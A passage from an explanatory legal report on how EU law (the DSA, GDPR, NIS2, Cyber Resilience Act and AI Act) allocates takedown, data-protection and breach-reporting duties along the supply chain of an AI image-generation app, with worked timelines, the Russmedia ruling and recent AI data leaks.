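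Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves, so the woman may write to the storage firm first. If her notice is precise, the firm has actual knowledge from then on, and Article 6 contains no exception for hosts that, like this one, cannot remove a single picture. The sensible course is for the firm to forward the notice to the app company with a short deadline and block the bucket if the company does not act. A court would probably accept a day's delay, given how much lawful material a block would take offline. A firm that forwarded the notice but did not follow up would run a real risk of liability.

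### Removing the picture in failure A

If the app company cooperates, it can take the picture offline within an hour. It should disable the link, delete the file from the bucket and only then purge the delivery network's copies, so that no visitor's request can refill the cache. It should also keep a record of the account, the prompt and the time, because the police or a court may want it.

The timetable below assumes that it does not cooperate. The dates show a reasonable pace for a picture that strangers can see, but the DSA does not set them.

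| Date in 2027 | Step | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The woman saves the link, a screenshot and the time. She sends the app company a full notice | The app company knows of the picture and can remove it |
| Tuesday 2 March | The link still works. She sends the notice to the delivery network and asks it to pass it on to the storage firm, which it does | The storage firm now has actual knowledge. The delivery network is still exempt |
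| Tuesday 2 March, later | The storage firm forwards the notice to the app company and allows 24 hours | The firm is acting on what it knows |
| Wednesday 3 March | The app company has not replied. The storage firm blocks public access to the bucket and tells the woman and the delivery network | The storage firm keeps its exemption. The network knows that the original is out of reach and must act |
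| Thursday 4 March | The delivery network purges its copies | The network keeps its exemption |
| Friday 5 March | If the picture still loads anywhere in the chain, she asks a court for an order | The exemptions do not prevent one |

The woman may not know which firm stores the file, because the link shows the app's own web address. The delivery network knows, because it fetches the picture from that firm, but the DSA doesn't oblige it to tell a private person. If it also refuses to forward her notice, she needs an answer from the app company or an order to identify the storage firm. Until she finds that firm, it has no knowledge on which to act.

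If the storage firm received the notice on 2 March and did nothing until the end of the month, it could not use the exemption against a claim over those four weeks. It did not know about the picture before 2 March, so it would still be exempt for that period. The app company probably has no exemption for this picture, so deleting the file on 1 March would limit the harm and help its defence but would not end her claim.

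Blocking the bucket does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. If somebody posted the picture on a social network, that network is a separate host, and it gains knowledge when it receives its own notice containing the address of the post.

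## Controller, processor and sub-processor for prompts and outputs

The GDPR gives most duties to the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and fewer to the processors that follow its instructions. These duties depend much less than the hosting exemption does on what a company knew about a particular file. The app company therefore owes duties to the people in its pictures before anyone complains.

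### When prompts and outputs are personal data

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The app company's database links every prompt to an account, so a prompt is personal data about the user even if it only describes a lighthouse. A prompt that names a neighbour is also personal data about the neighbour. A picture is personal data about anyone viewers could recognise in it.

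False information about a person can still be personal data. In its *Russmedia* ruling of December 2025, the Court of Justice treated a false claim about a woman's sex life as both personal and sensitive data (Woods, 2025, *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*). Article 9 of the GDPR protects sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sex life, most strictly. A company may process such data only under narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent.

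A chatbot's invented story about a real person is therefore personal data, and the person can ask the controller to correct or erase it. The picture in failure A relates to the woman even though no camera recorded the scene. Woods regards non-consensual intimate images as clearly sensitive. A picture of an invented person is normally personal data only about the user who made it.

Removing names from prompts may not take an app outside the GDPR. A system may process personal data in its intermediate steps even if neither the input nor the output contains any, according to a Council of Europe draft of August 2026 described in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026). For example, an assistant might read a user's old messages to answer a neutral question. The draft interprets a separate treaty, Convention 108+, so it can be persuasive but not binding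 in interpreting the GDPR.

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. It doesn't cover a user who makes a holiday picture for the family album, but it probably does once anyone on the internet can open the picture. Under Recital 18, the exclusion doesn't extend to companies that supply the means for such activities, so the app company can't rely on it.

### Who decides why and how

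Companies that together determine the purposes and means of processing are joint controllers. They must agree which of them does what, but people can exercise their data rights against any of them. The term "sub-processor" comes from contracts, and the GDPR's phrase is "another processor" that a processor engages.

No controller chooses every technical detail, so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, distinguishes between essential and non-essential means of processing. Essential means include which data to process, about whom, for how long, and who may receive them. A processor can choose the non-essential means, such as the type of disk. The law firm BDK Advokati notes in its summary *EDPB Opinion 22/2024* that choosing the processors is also a decision on essential means.

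Under this test, the app company is a controller because it decided to sell pictures, to save each one with its prompt, and to use these contractors. It remains a controller even if its staff never open the bucket, since a company can be a controller without having access to the data.

| Company | What it handles | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| App company | Accounts, prompts, uploads and pictures | Controller |
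| Managed model platform | Prompt and picture while the model runs | Processor |
| Managed model platform | Copy in its abuse log | Probably controller |
| Storage firm | Bucket and backups | Processor |
| Delivery network | Cached copies | Processor |
| Developer | Nothing, since the platform runs the model | None for these data |

The platform, the storage firm and the delivery network are all direct processors here, because the app company has a contract with each. If the platform forwarded prompts to the developer's servers, the developer would become the platform's sub-processor. The storage firm would also be a sub-processor if the platform arranged the storage.

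Roles are harder to assign in white-label services. A seller that commissions an app and decides what data it collects is a controller, even if it has never accessed the storage, and the builder is its processor. But a builder that keeps its own user accounts across several brands, or reuses the pictures to improve its product, decides some of the purposes itself. The seller and builder are then joint controllers, or separate controllers for different uses of the data. This is true even if their contract calls the builder a processor, because each company's role depends on what it actually decides.

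### What Article 28 requires

A controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance, and the two must have a binding written contract, which can be electronic. Cloud customers usually accept one by ticking a box. The contract must describe the processing: its subject, duration, nature and purpose, the types of data and the groups of people concerned. It must also oblige the processor to:

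- process the data only on the controller's documented instructions;
- keep them confidential and secure;
- help the controller answer requests from individuals, such as a request for deletion;
- help it with its own security and breach-reporting duties under Articles 32 to 36;
- delete or return the data when the service ends, as the controller chooses;
- supply the information needed to show compliance, and allow audits.

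A processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages a sub-processor. The authorisation can name one company or be general. Cloud contracts usually use a general authorisation, which requires the processor to tell the controller about changes to its sub-processors so that the controller can object. A small customer that objects often has to leave the service.

The processor must impose the same data protection obligations on the sub-processor by contract. If the sub-processor fails to meet them, the processor remains fully liable to the controller. So if the platform's sub-processor ignores a deletion instruction, the app company can hold the platform liable even though it has no contract with the sub-processor.

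Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that infringes the regulation by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. It then needs its own legal basis, has to inform the people concerned, and is responsible for the result.

### How far down the chain the app company must look

A controller can have dozens of processors, and each may have sub-processors of its own. In 2024 the Danish data protection authority asked how much a controller has to know about these processors and sub-processors. The EDPB answered that October in its *Opinion 22/2024*, which explains what controllers owe when they use processors and sub-processors.

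The controller must always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available. According to HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*, the controller also needs a description of the processing, with a clear split of responsibilities. These requirements apply equally to a low-risk photo app and a hospital.

The controller must also check that every company in the chain can meet its GDPR obligations, though how thoroughly it checks can depend on the risk. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, adds that the controller must check the safeguards when data are transferred onward to other countries. The controller does not have to read every contract between its processors and their sub-processors. According to a summary on Mondaq, it decides case by case whether it needs to see them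 to demonstrate compliance.

For the image app, this means collecting all three contractors' sub-processor lists, keeping them current, and checking the platform and the storage firm more closely because they handle whole pictures and prompts. A small company can do this in a few days, but it may not learn much, since it will mostly be comparing certificates that the cloud firms have published about themselves.

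Later guidance has not changed the test. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, published in July 2026, the roles of the companies involved in collecting training data from the web depend on the facts of each case. The Commission and the EDPB are also preparing joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR. Stakeholders were still waiting for a first draft in June 2026, when the IAPP reported that a final version could follow by the end of the year.

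### A current chain: Claude inside Microsoft Copilot

Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can use Anthropic's Claude models. If an engineering firm in Lyon asks Copilot to summarise a staff survey with Claude, the firm is the controller, Microsoft is its processor and Anthropic is normally a sub-processor. These roles have changed repeatedly in about a year.

When Microsoft introduced the option in September 2025, its own customer agreements, including the data protection terms, did not cover Claude. Customers who switched it on shared their data with Anthropic under Anthropic's terms (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants*, 2025). According to Microsoft, Anthropic became a sub-processor under Microsoft's contract on 7 January 2026. By June 2026 Microsoft had added an exception for certain preview models, for which Anthropic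 stores customer data and acts as what Microsoft calls an "independent data processor".

| Use of Claude in Copilot | Anthropic's role, as Microsoft describes it | Default for EU customers |
|---|---|---|
| General Copilot setting | Sub-processor | Off |
| Copilot inside Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in summer 2026 | Sub-processor | On for accounts created after 25 March 2026; varies for older ones |
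| Preview models with data retention | Independent processor under Anthropic's own terms | Off |

The general setting was still off for EU customers around August 2026, according to the company blog Everywan. The separate setting for office apps is easier to miss, and Microsoft refers older EU customers to their account's message centre to find out whether it is on by default. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary is its commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. Where the office setting is on, Claude has processed Excel and PowerPoint data outside that boundary since 4 May 2026, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*.

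The firm in Lyon therefore can't rely on a list of sub-processors it downloaded when it signed up. Under Opinion 22/2024, it needs to know that Anthropic is in the processing chain and that the data may leave the EU. Both can depend on a setting its administrator has never changed.

### Training on customers' data

If the platform used the app company's prompts and pictures to train a new model to sell to everyone, it would be acting for its own purpose. This would make it a controller even if the contract allowed the training, because the ordinary definition covers whoever sets the purpose. If the contract forbade the training, the platform would be a controller under Article 28(10) and would also be in breach of contract.

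The app company's permission wouldn't be enough to cover the people in the pictures. The app company would be giving those people's data to another controller for a new purpose, and both companies would need a legal basis for that. Fine-tuning a private version of the model for the app company alone is different, since the platform does that on the app company's behalf.

Terms for business customers often exclude training. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation rules out both retention and training for the models Microsoft hosts itself, but there is no clear statement of what Anthropic retains for Claude models sold through the same catalogue. A buyer should get Anthropic's retention terms in writing before sending anyone's photographs.

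Regulators are now scrutinizing training on data about people who never used a service. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that AI agents could read. The commission told them that this would not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The people who wrote those messages would hardly have known that an agent was reading them, much as the man in failure D did not know that the app had his photograph.

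### Who controls the abuse log

Whether a platform acts as a controller or a processor is less clear for abuse-monitoring logs than for training. The argument for treating it as a processor is that every cloud service needs protection against misuse, the customer benefits from that protection, and the contract describes the logging in advance. On this view, the customer instructs the platform to keep the logs by signing the contract. The EDPB accepts that a processor can offer a standard service on standard terms, so a small app company's lack of power to negotiate doesn't make the platform a controller.

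The argument for controller status starts from the purpose of the log. The platform searches the log for breaches of its own rules, including breaches by the customer whose data it is reading. It also decides how long to keep the entries and which ones a person should see, which are decisions about the essential means of processing. If it reports suspected child abuse material to the authorities, it does so on its own account, and no customer could instruct it to stop.

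Controller status fits these facts better, at least for logs that staff review or that a customer can't switch off. A short technical log that the platform uses only to fix faults in the customer's service can remain within the processor's role. Microsoft's label for Anthropic's preview models doesn't settle this. If Anthropic keeps the data to enforce its own rules, calling it a "processor" in the contract doesn't make that the customer's purpose.

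Anthropic requires AWS to keep a log for three of its text models, and so has influenced why the log exists and how long it is kept. The two companies may well be joint controllers of that log, even if Anthropic never sees an entry, because a controller doesn't need access to the data.

A controller of the log has to answer deletion requests itself and can't refer people back to the app company. According to the EDPB's September 2026 announcement of draft guidelines on fines, an authority that wants to impose a fine looks at who is bound by the provision in question. For a log kept too long, that would be the platform. The app company must still tell its users that the platform receives their data.

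### The Russmedia ruling

In August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on the Romanian online marketplace publi24.ro, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The advertisement included photographs of her and her telephone number, used without her consent. Russmedia, the site's owner, removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

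A woman sued Russmedia, and a court in Cluj-Napoca awarded her €7,000. A second court overturned the award because it considered Russmedia a mere host, and a third referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), describes the facts and the outcome.

The Court held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, together with the advertiser. The advertisement reached the public only because of the marketplace, and Russmedia was not publishing it solely for the advertiser. According to Woods, the Court relied on the facts that Russmedia's terms let it copy, modify, distribute and pass on the content, that it allowed anonymous advertisements, and that it set the parameters for showing them. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had taken a different view.

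According to the official wording in *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), a marketplace must, before publication, identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person the data concern. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the advertiser shows that the person explicitly consented or that another exception in Article 9 applies. It must also take appropriate measures to stop other sites from copying such advertisements, although it is not automatically liable if one is copied.

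Russmedia could not rely on the hosting exemption for breaches of these GDPR duties. Removing the advertisement within an hour, though exemplary under the rules for hosts, did not excuse the failure to check it before publication. The case concerned the e-Commerce Directive, which expressly excluded data protection from its scope. The DSA instead applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR, and Woods thinks it unclear whether this changes the answer. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) takes the ruling to cover the DSA as well, and that is the more likely outcome. Wünschelbaum argues in *Without Prejudice to What?* that the phrase keeps the GDPR as the framework within which courts assess the requirements of the newer laws. An exemption that cancelled GDPR duties would instead let the DSA override the GDPR.

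The ruling is harder to reconcile with the ban on general monitoring, because a marketplace can hardly find the advertisements that contain sensitive data without examining all of them. The Court said that this is not general monitoring but, as Woods notes, did not explain why.

### Does Russmedia reach the image app?

The app company is a controller under the ordinary test, however broadly *Russmedia* applies. The dispute is over whether the company must also check its pictures before a public link goes live, as a marketplace must check advertisements.

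Techdirt's *EU's Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible To Run A User-Generated* (2025), a hostile commentary, reads the ruling as covering practically every website that hosts users' content. On that reading the app is clearly covered, because its link makes the picture available to the whole internet, as the marketplace did with the advertisement. The app's software also drew the picture, so the company had more influence over the content than Russmedia had. *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026), from the German law firm Heuking, gives less weight to the "host" label than to the operator's rights in the content and the design of its service. If the app company's terms allow it to use customers' pictures in its advertising, as many such terms do, it closely resembles Russmedia.

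The opposing view is that the ruling depended on unusual facts. A commentary on LexBlog urges caution because the case involved a severe breach of privacy, sensitive data and a marketplace. Orrick's *Are Operators of Online Marketplaces Responsible for User Content Under the GDPR?* (2025) stresses the condition that the operator also processes the data for its own commercial purposes. The operator of an app that stores a picture for its user, under terms that claim no right to reuse it, could argue that it publishes nothing, because the link is not listed in any directory and the user decides who gets it.

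The second argument is strong enough to cover ordinary pictures in private accounts, but not the picture in failure A. The app company's own software made that sexualised image, so the company can't claim that it merely passed it on, and anyone could open the image once the link worked without a login. The duty to check is also easier for a generator to meet than for a marketplace, because the app already processes every prompt and picture. A filter that stops sexual pictures of real people would do much to satisfy both *Russmedia* and the AI Act's ban. The case for a check is even stronger for a public gallery.

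The explicit consent rule does not apply to other content users make, because the Court's specific checks concern sensitive data. The app company needs a legal basis to store a picture of a man on a beach, but it need not verify his identity first.

### Does it reach the storage firm?

One sentence of the reasoning could cover a storage firm, since the picture is on the internet only because of the firm's servers, just as the advertisement was there only because of the marketplace. Russmedia lost even though it also argued, according to the legal journal eucrim, that its role was purely technical.

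Russmedia had reserved the right to use the content, whereas an ordinary storage contract gives the storage firm only the rights it needs to run the service. The storage firm doesn't design the page or sell advertising beside the picture, and the app company decides in the bucket's settings whether strangers may open the picture. Because the storage firm has no purpose of its own, it is a processor, and the controller has the duty to check pictures before publication. The same is true of the delivery network.

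The firm would no longer be only a processor if it began to analyse customers' pictures to train its own models or sell advertising. Even as a processor, it has its own duties, notably on security, and the hosting exemption is unlikely to excuse a breach of them.

### Failure D: tracing the deletion

The man in failure D has found a harmless picture of himself on a public link. A user made it from a holiday photograph on 20 April 2027, and the man writes to the app company on 3 May. He has no contract with the company and never consented, so its likely legal basis for holding his picture is "legitimate interests", meaning its own and the user's interest in providing the service. He can object to processing on that basis, and the company must then stop and erase the data unless it shows compelling grounds that override his interests.

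It has one month to reply, until 3 June. It can extend this by two months only for complex or numerous requests, and a request about one picture doesn't qualify. It may ask for the link, and for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who he is, but it shouldn't build a face-recognition database to find him.

The user may want to keep the picture, and her wishes count, but they are a poor reason to leave the link open to the public. They carry more weight for a private copy in her account, and a court could let the app company keep that file if it closes the link. Still, the company has no strong interest in storing an altered picture of a stranger who objects, so deleting it is safer. The user can keep her own photograph on her phone, where the GDPR doesn't apply.

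If the company decides to delete, it has to deal with more than the file behind the link:

| Copy | Who acts | When it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Public link and database entry | App company | Same day |
| Generated picture in the bucket | App company gives the command, storage firm carries it out | Same day for visitors, later on disk |
| Uploaded holiday photograph and any prompt that names him | App company | Same day, if it remembers them |
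| Cached copies | App company purges them through the delivery network | Minutes after the purge |
| Recoverable copy and backups | Storage firm | Days to months |
| Abuse log | Platform | 20 May, if it keeps entries for 30 days |

The uploaded photograph is the copy most likely to be kept by mistake. It shows the man as clearly as the generated picture does, and it may be in a different folder.

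It usually isn't possible to delete a single file from a backup. If the storage firm handles deletion as Google Cloud's older white paper described, a picture the app company deletes on 4 May could stay in a backup until about the end of October. The GDPR has no exception for backups, but an unused copy that expires on a fixed date is much easier to defend than one with no end date. The app company should keep a list of deleted file numbers, so that restoring a backup doesn't bring the picture back, and tell the man when the last copy will expire.

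Under Article 19, the app company must tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The platform is a recipient. If it controls its own log, it must decide for itself whether it can keep the entry until 20 May. It probably can, since abuse checks are a legitimate reason to keep it for a few weeks. Because the app company made the picture public, Article 17 also requires it to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that he has asked them to erase their copies. These include any website that the company knows has reposted the picture.

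A court order can prevent a company from deleting data as promised. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order also covered data from business customers using the API, except those whose agreements required OpenAI to keep nothing. An app company whose data was covered could not keep a promise to delete its users' data within 30 days, because OpenAI had to keep its copies. The obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025.

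The GDPR lets a controller refuse erasure to the extent that it needs the data for legal claims, but that is a weak justification for keeping every customer's output. Its exception for legal obligations covers only EU and member-state law, so a US order doesn't qualify. Similarly, a processor may depart from the controller's instructions only where EU or member-state law requires it. If the platform received such a US order in May 2027, the app company should ask it to isolate the man's picture from every other use, and should tell him that one copy remains, who holds it and why.

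## Who must secure stored outputs and report a leak

In failure B, a mistaken setting opened the app company's storage bucket and a stranger copied its contents. A typical cloud contract would make the app company responsible, but EU law gives the storage firm security duties too.

### The shared-responsibility model

Under the shared-responsibility model, each side's security work depends on how much of the service it runs. A customer that rents bare storage has the most to do, and a company that resells a finished service has the least.

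| Task | Raw storage | Managed model platform | White-label service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Storage firm | Platform | The builder's cloud firm |
| Patches | Storage firm for its service, customer for its own app | Platform for the machines and model software, customer for its own app | Builder for the app, its cloud firm for the machines |
| Encryption | Storage firm encrypts the disks, customer adds anything stronger | Platform, for the copies it keeps | Builder |
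| Access settings | Customer | Customer decides which staff and programs can call the model | Builder for the storage, seller for its own staff accounts |
| Keys | Customer guards its access keys; storage firm usually manages the encryption keys | Customer guards its API key | Builder; seller guards its administrator passwords |
| Logs | Customer usually has to switch on detailed logs and read them | Platform keeps abuse logs, customer logs its own requests | Builder |

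Disk encryption would not have helped in failure B. A storage service automatically decrypts each file for anyone the access settings allow, so disk encryption protects data on a stolen disk but not in an open bucket. The app company could have encrypted the prompts itself before storing them, so that the stranger copied only unreadable text. Encrypting the pictures is harder, because anyone with a public link has to be able to see them.

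On AWS, detailed logging of who opened which file is off until the customer turns it on. Without those logs, the app company can't show after a leak that the stranger took only some of the files, so it has to assume the stranger took them all.

A white-label seller is in the weakest position, because it may be the controller without being able to check any of these settings.

### What the GDPR requires of both companies

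The cloud industry's shared-responsibility model describes who does the work, but it is not a law. Article 32 of the GDPR requires both the controller and the processor to take security measures appropriate to the risk, given the state of the art, the cost and the kind of data. Its examples include encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing. A contract can influence what is appropriate for each company, but it cannot remove either company's duty.

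Authorities enforce the security duty against both controllers and processors. In January 2021 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a website operator €150,000 and its processor €75,000 because both had been too slow to put effective defences in place against attacks in which strangers tried stolen passwords on customers' accounts.

The security of a bucket full of private pictures and prompts shouldn't depend on one employee never making a mistake. The app company could block public access for its whole account, require a second person to approve changes, and set an alarm for any change to the access settings. It could also keep the bucket closed and let only the delivery network read from it, so that public links would still work but nobody could list the files. Deleting old pictures on a schedule would limit the loss if these measures failed.

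In December 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a leak does not by itself prove a breach of Article 32, but that the controller has to prove its security measures were appropriate. The app company would struggle to prove this if a single wrong setting could expose all the stored outputs.

The maximum fine for breaching Articles 32 to 34 of the GDPR is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR has no lower maximum for small companies, so an app company with a turnover of €4 million could legally be fined up to €10 million. In practice the fine would be far lower, because the authority has to keep it proportionate.

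### Security law for cloud firms, products and AI

The **NIS2 Directive** covers medium-sized and large companies, roughly from 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, in the sectors it lists, including data centres. It very likely covers the three infrastructure contractors, but the app company is probably too small. Covered companies must control access, keep backups, handle incidents and secure their supply chains, which means considering the weaknesses and security practices of each direct supplier. This last duty covers suppliers, so it doesn't require the storage firm to inspect the app company, which is its customer.

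The **Cyber Resilience Act** applies to products with digital elements, such as a phone app that users download. A product includes its "remote data processing", meaning processing at a distance that the manufacturer designed, or had designed under its responsibility, and that the product needs for one of its functions. The server software that the app company wrote would qualify. The storage firm's general service probably would not, because the firm designed it for all its customers. An app that runs only in a web browser is generally outside the Act.

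The main duties, including secure default settings, start in December 2027 and will not cover a version sold before then unless the company substantially modifies it. The reporting duty is already in force and covers older products. For a downloadable app, the company must report a severe security incident within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and submit a final report a month later. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

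**The AI Act.** The Act offers almost no protection in failure B. High-risk systems will have to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, but the image app is not a high-risk system. The duty to protect models with systemic risk against theft does little to protect customers' pictures in another company's storage bucket.

### Leaks since 2025

The five cases below differ in who made the mistake and how much outsiders could see.

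| Leak | Who found it | What was open | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Wiz, a security company | More than a million log lines, including chats and secret keys | A DeepSeek database without a login |
| GenNomis, March 2025 | Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher | More than 90,000 images and files, including prompts and apparent child abuse images | A database without a password; it is unclear who managed it |
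| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Mixpanel itself | Names, email addresses and approximate locations of OpenAI's API customers; number unpublished | An attacker got into the contractor's systems |
| 302.ai, October 2026 | The news site Cybernews | 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs | An open storage bucket |
| Apps built with Lovable, November 2026 | Crissy Field | Databases of 24,664 apps, out of 159,041 checked | Access settings in the apps' databases |

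The case of GenNomis, a South Korean image generator, is the closest to the example. Fowler reported the database, which was soon closed, but could not tell whether GenNomis or a contractor ran it, and the people in the pictures could not have known whom to blame.

The 302.ai leak happened at an intermediary, a company that sells access to many developers' models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) puts the files at 22.7 terabytes, and nobody had confirmed any malicious access. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, gives a slightly higher count. The storage was apparently on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A business that had built its own app on 302.ai could have been the controller of some of the leaked chats without having seen the storage bucket.

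In the Lovable cases, the customer may not have known there was a setting to check. Lovable builds apps from written descriptions, and its users often can't program. MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026) reports that the open databases contained passports, contracts and more than 200,000 messages. Two months earlier, CHIP Online's *AI ile hazırlanan uygulamalar binlerce kişinin verisini açıkta bırakıyor* (2026) described about 16,000 open databases at Supabase, a company that hosts databases for many such apps. They contained names, addresses, telephone numbers and passwords. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, blames faulty access rights in apps that AI had built. The shared-responsibility model makes customers responsible for access settings, which is much less reasonable when a tool chose the settings for someone who has never heard of them than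 when a programmer chose them.

Default settings cause leaks in professional tools too. In *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking*, Fadilpašić (2026) blamed the default settings of xAI's programming assistant for exposing confidential data.

Regulators have been much less visible than the people who find the leaks. Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's use of Italians' data the day after Wiz published its findings, but it did so because DeepSeek had given poor answers about what data it collected and on what legal basis. South Korea's authority had new downloads of the app suspended in February 2025, and Berlin's reported the app to Apple and Google that June because it sent data to China unlawfully. None of these measures was a penalty for leaving the database open. No data protection authority appears to have made a public decision in the other four cases.

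### Failure B, hour by hour

A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. Under Article 33, a processor must tell the controller about a breach "without undue delay". The controller must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

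Suppose that a security researcher finds the open bucket and contacts the storage firm.

| February 2027 | What happens | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 5, 16:00 | An employee opens the bucket by mistake | The app company may already be in breach of Article 32 |
| Sunday 7, 02:00 | A stranger copies the files | A personal data breach, which nobody has noticed |
| Tuesday 9, 09:00 | The researcher sends the storage firm the bucket's address and a list of files | The storage firm has to check promptly |
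| Tuesday 9, 12:00 | The storage firm confirms the report and telephones the app company | The processor has done its duty; the controller's 72 hours begin |
| Tuesday 9, 12:30 | The app company closes the bucket, saves the logs and replaces any passwords stored there | This limits the harm |
| Tuesday 9, 18:00 | The logs show the copying on Sunday | The risk is high, so Article 34 applies |
| Wednesday 10, 12:00 | The app company has written to its users and published a notice | Article 34 has no fixed number of hours, but a day is prompt. If the app is a download, its 24-hour warning under the Cyber Resilience Act is also due |
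| Friday 12, 12:00 | Last moment to notify the data protection authority | Article 33 |

The app company can report what it knows on Tuesday evening and add the rest later, because Article 33 allows approximate numbers and information in stages. It shouldn't wait until Friday. It must also keep its own record of the breach, including the facts, the effects and what it did about them.

The notice on Wednesday matters because many of the people affected, such as a friend in an uploaded photograph, have no account, and the company doesn't have their email addresses. Article 34 allows a public notice where contacting everyone individually would take disproportionate effort. The message should be specific enough to be useful, for example by warning people that blackmailers may contact them.

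The start of the 72 hours is easy to dispute. Under the EDPB's guidelines on breach notification, a controller is considered aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data and, in principle, once its processor has told it of the breach. If the researcher had sent only a vague message, the app company could have taken a short time to check before the period began.

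A processor's delay doesn't always give the controller more time to report a breach. In December 2020 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 over a bug that made private tweets public. Twitter's US parent, the processor, was late to tell its Irish company, the controller, but the commission held that the Irish company should have known about the breach several days earlier. If the storage firm had left the researcher's message unread until the following week, the app company could argue that it couldn't control how quickly a large supplier read its messages. That argument is stronger than Twitter's, but the company would need to show that it had chosen a reliable processor and agreed with it on a way to report incidents.

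The Mixpanel case shows how slowly details of a leak can pass between companies. Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's developer website, noticed an attack on 9 November 2025 and told OpenAI that it was investigating. It gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI informed the public the next day. The data included no prompts or outputs, so the risk was much lower than in failure B, but sixteen days would be far too long if a bucket of intimate pictures had leaked.

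### When the storage firm's own systems fail

The NIS2 deadlines matter more if the fault lies with the storage firm. Suppose that an intruder breaks into its systems and copies the same bucket, and that the firm notices at 08:00 on Tuesday 9 February. The firm has to report to the national cybersecurity authority or incident response team in stages:

- By 08:00 on Wednesday 10 February, an early warning, including whether it suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries.
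- By 08:00 on Friday 12 February, a notification with a first assessment of how severe the incident is.
- Within one month of that notification, so by 12 March if it used the whole 72 hours, a final report on the cause, the effects and the remedies.

The storage firm must also tell the app company without undue delay, and the app company's 72 hours to report under the GDPR start then. The storage firm's early warning and the app company's report cover the same files but go to different authorities, and neither replaces the other.

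NIS2 requires firms to report only significant incidents. In the original failure B, the storage firm probably has nothing to report, because its service did what the customer had set it to do. However, a 2024 EU implementing regulation counts a cloud incident as significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of data related to the cloud service, and an authority could read that broadly enough to cover the stranger's copying. Under NIS2, a notification does not by itself increase the sender's liability, so a cautious firm loses little by sending an early warning.

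### The deadline is still 72 hours

The EU has not yet changed the deadline. The European Commission proposed a longer one in November 2025, as part of the "digital omnibus" package, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, and that Parliament should settle its own in February. Negotiations between Parliament and the Council can start only after that, and any line of the text can still change (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

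| | GDPR now | Commission proposal | Council position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which breaches to report to the authority | All, unless a risk is unlikely | Those likely to cause a high risk | Those likely to cause a high risk |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 96 hours | 96 hours |
| Where to report | Data protection authority | One EU entry point | One entry point in each country |

The higher threshold would matter more than the extra day. Companies would have to tell the authority only about breaches that they must already tell the affected people about, which Taylor Wessing calls a significant change. The app company would still have to report Failure B, because strangers have intimate pictures and prompts, but its deadline would move from noon on Friday to noon on Saturday. If the bucket had contained only pictures of lighthouses with no account names, the company could have fixed the setting without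 telling the authority.

The case for this is reasonable because authorities receive many reports about harmless mistakes. The EDPB and the EU institutions' data protection supervisor supported both changes in February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The drawback is that authorities would no longer see small leaks that show a pattern, such as one database host whose customers keep making the same mistake.

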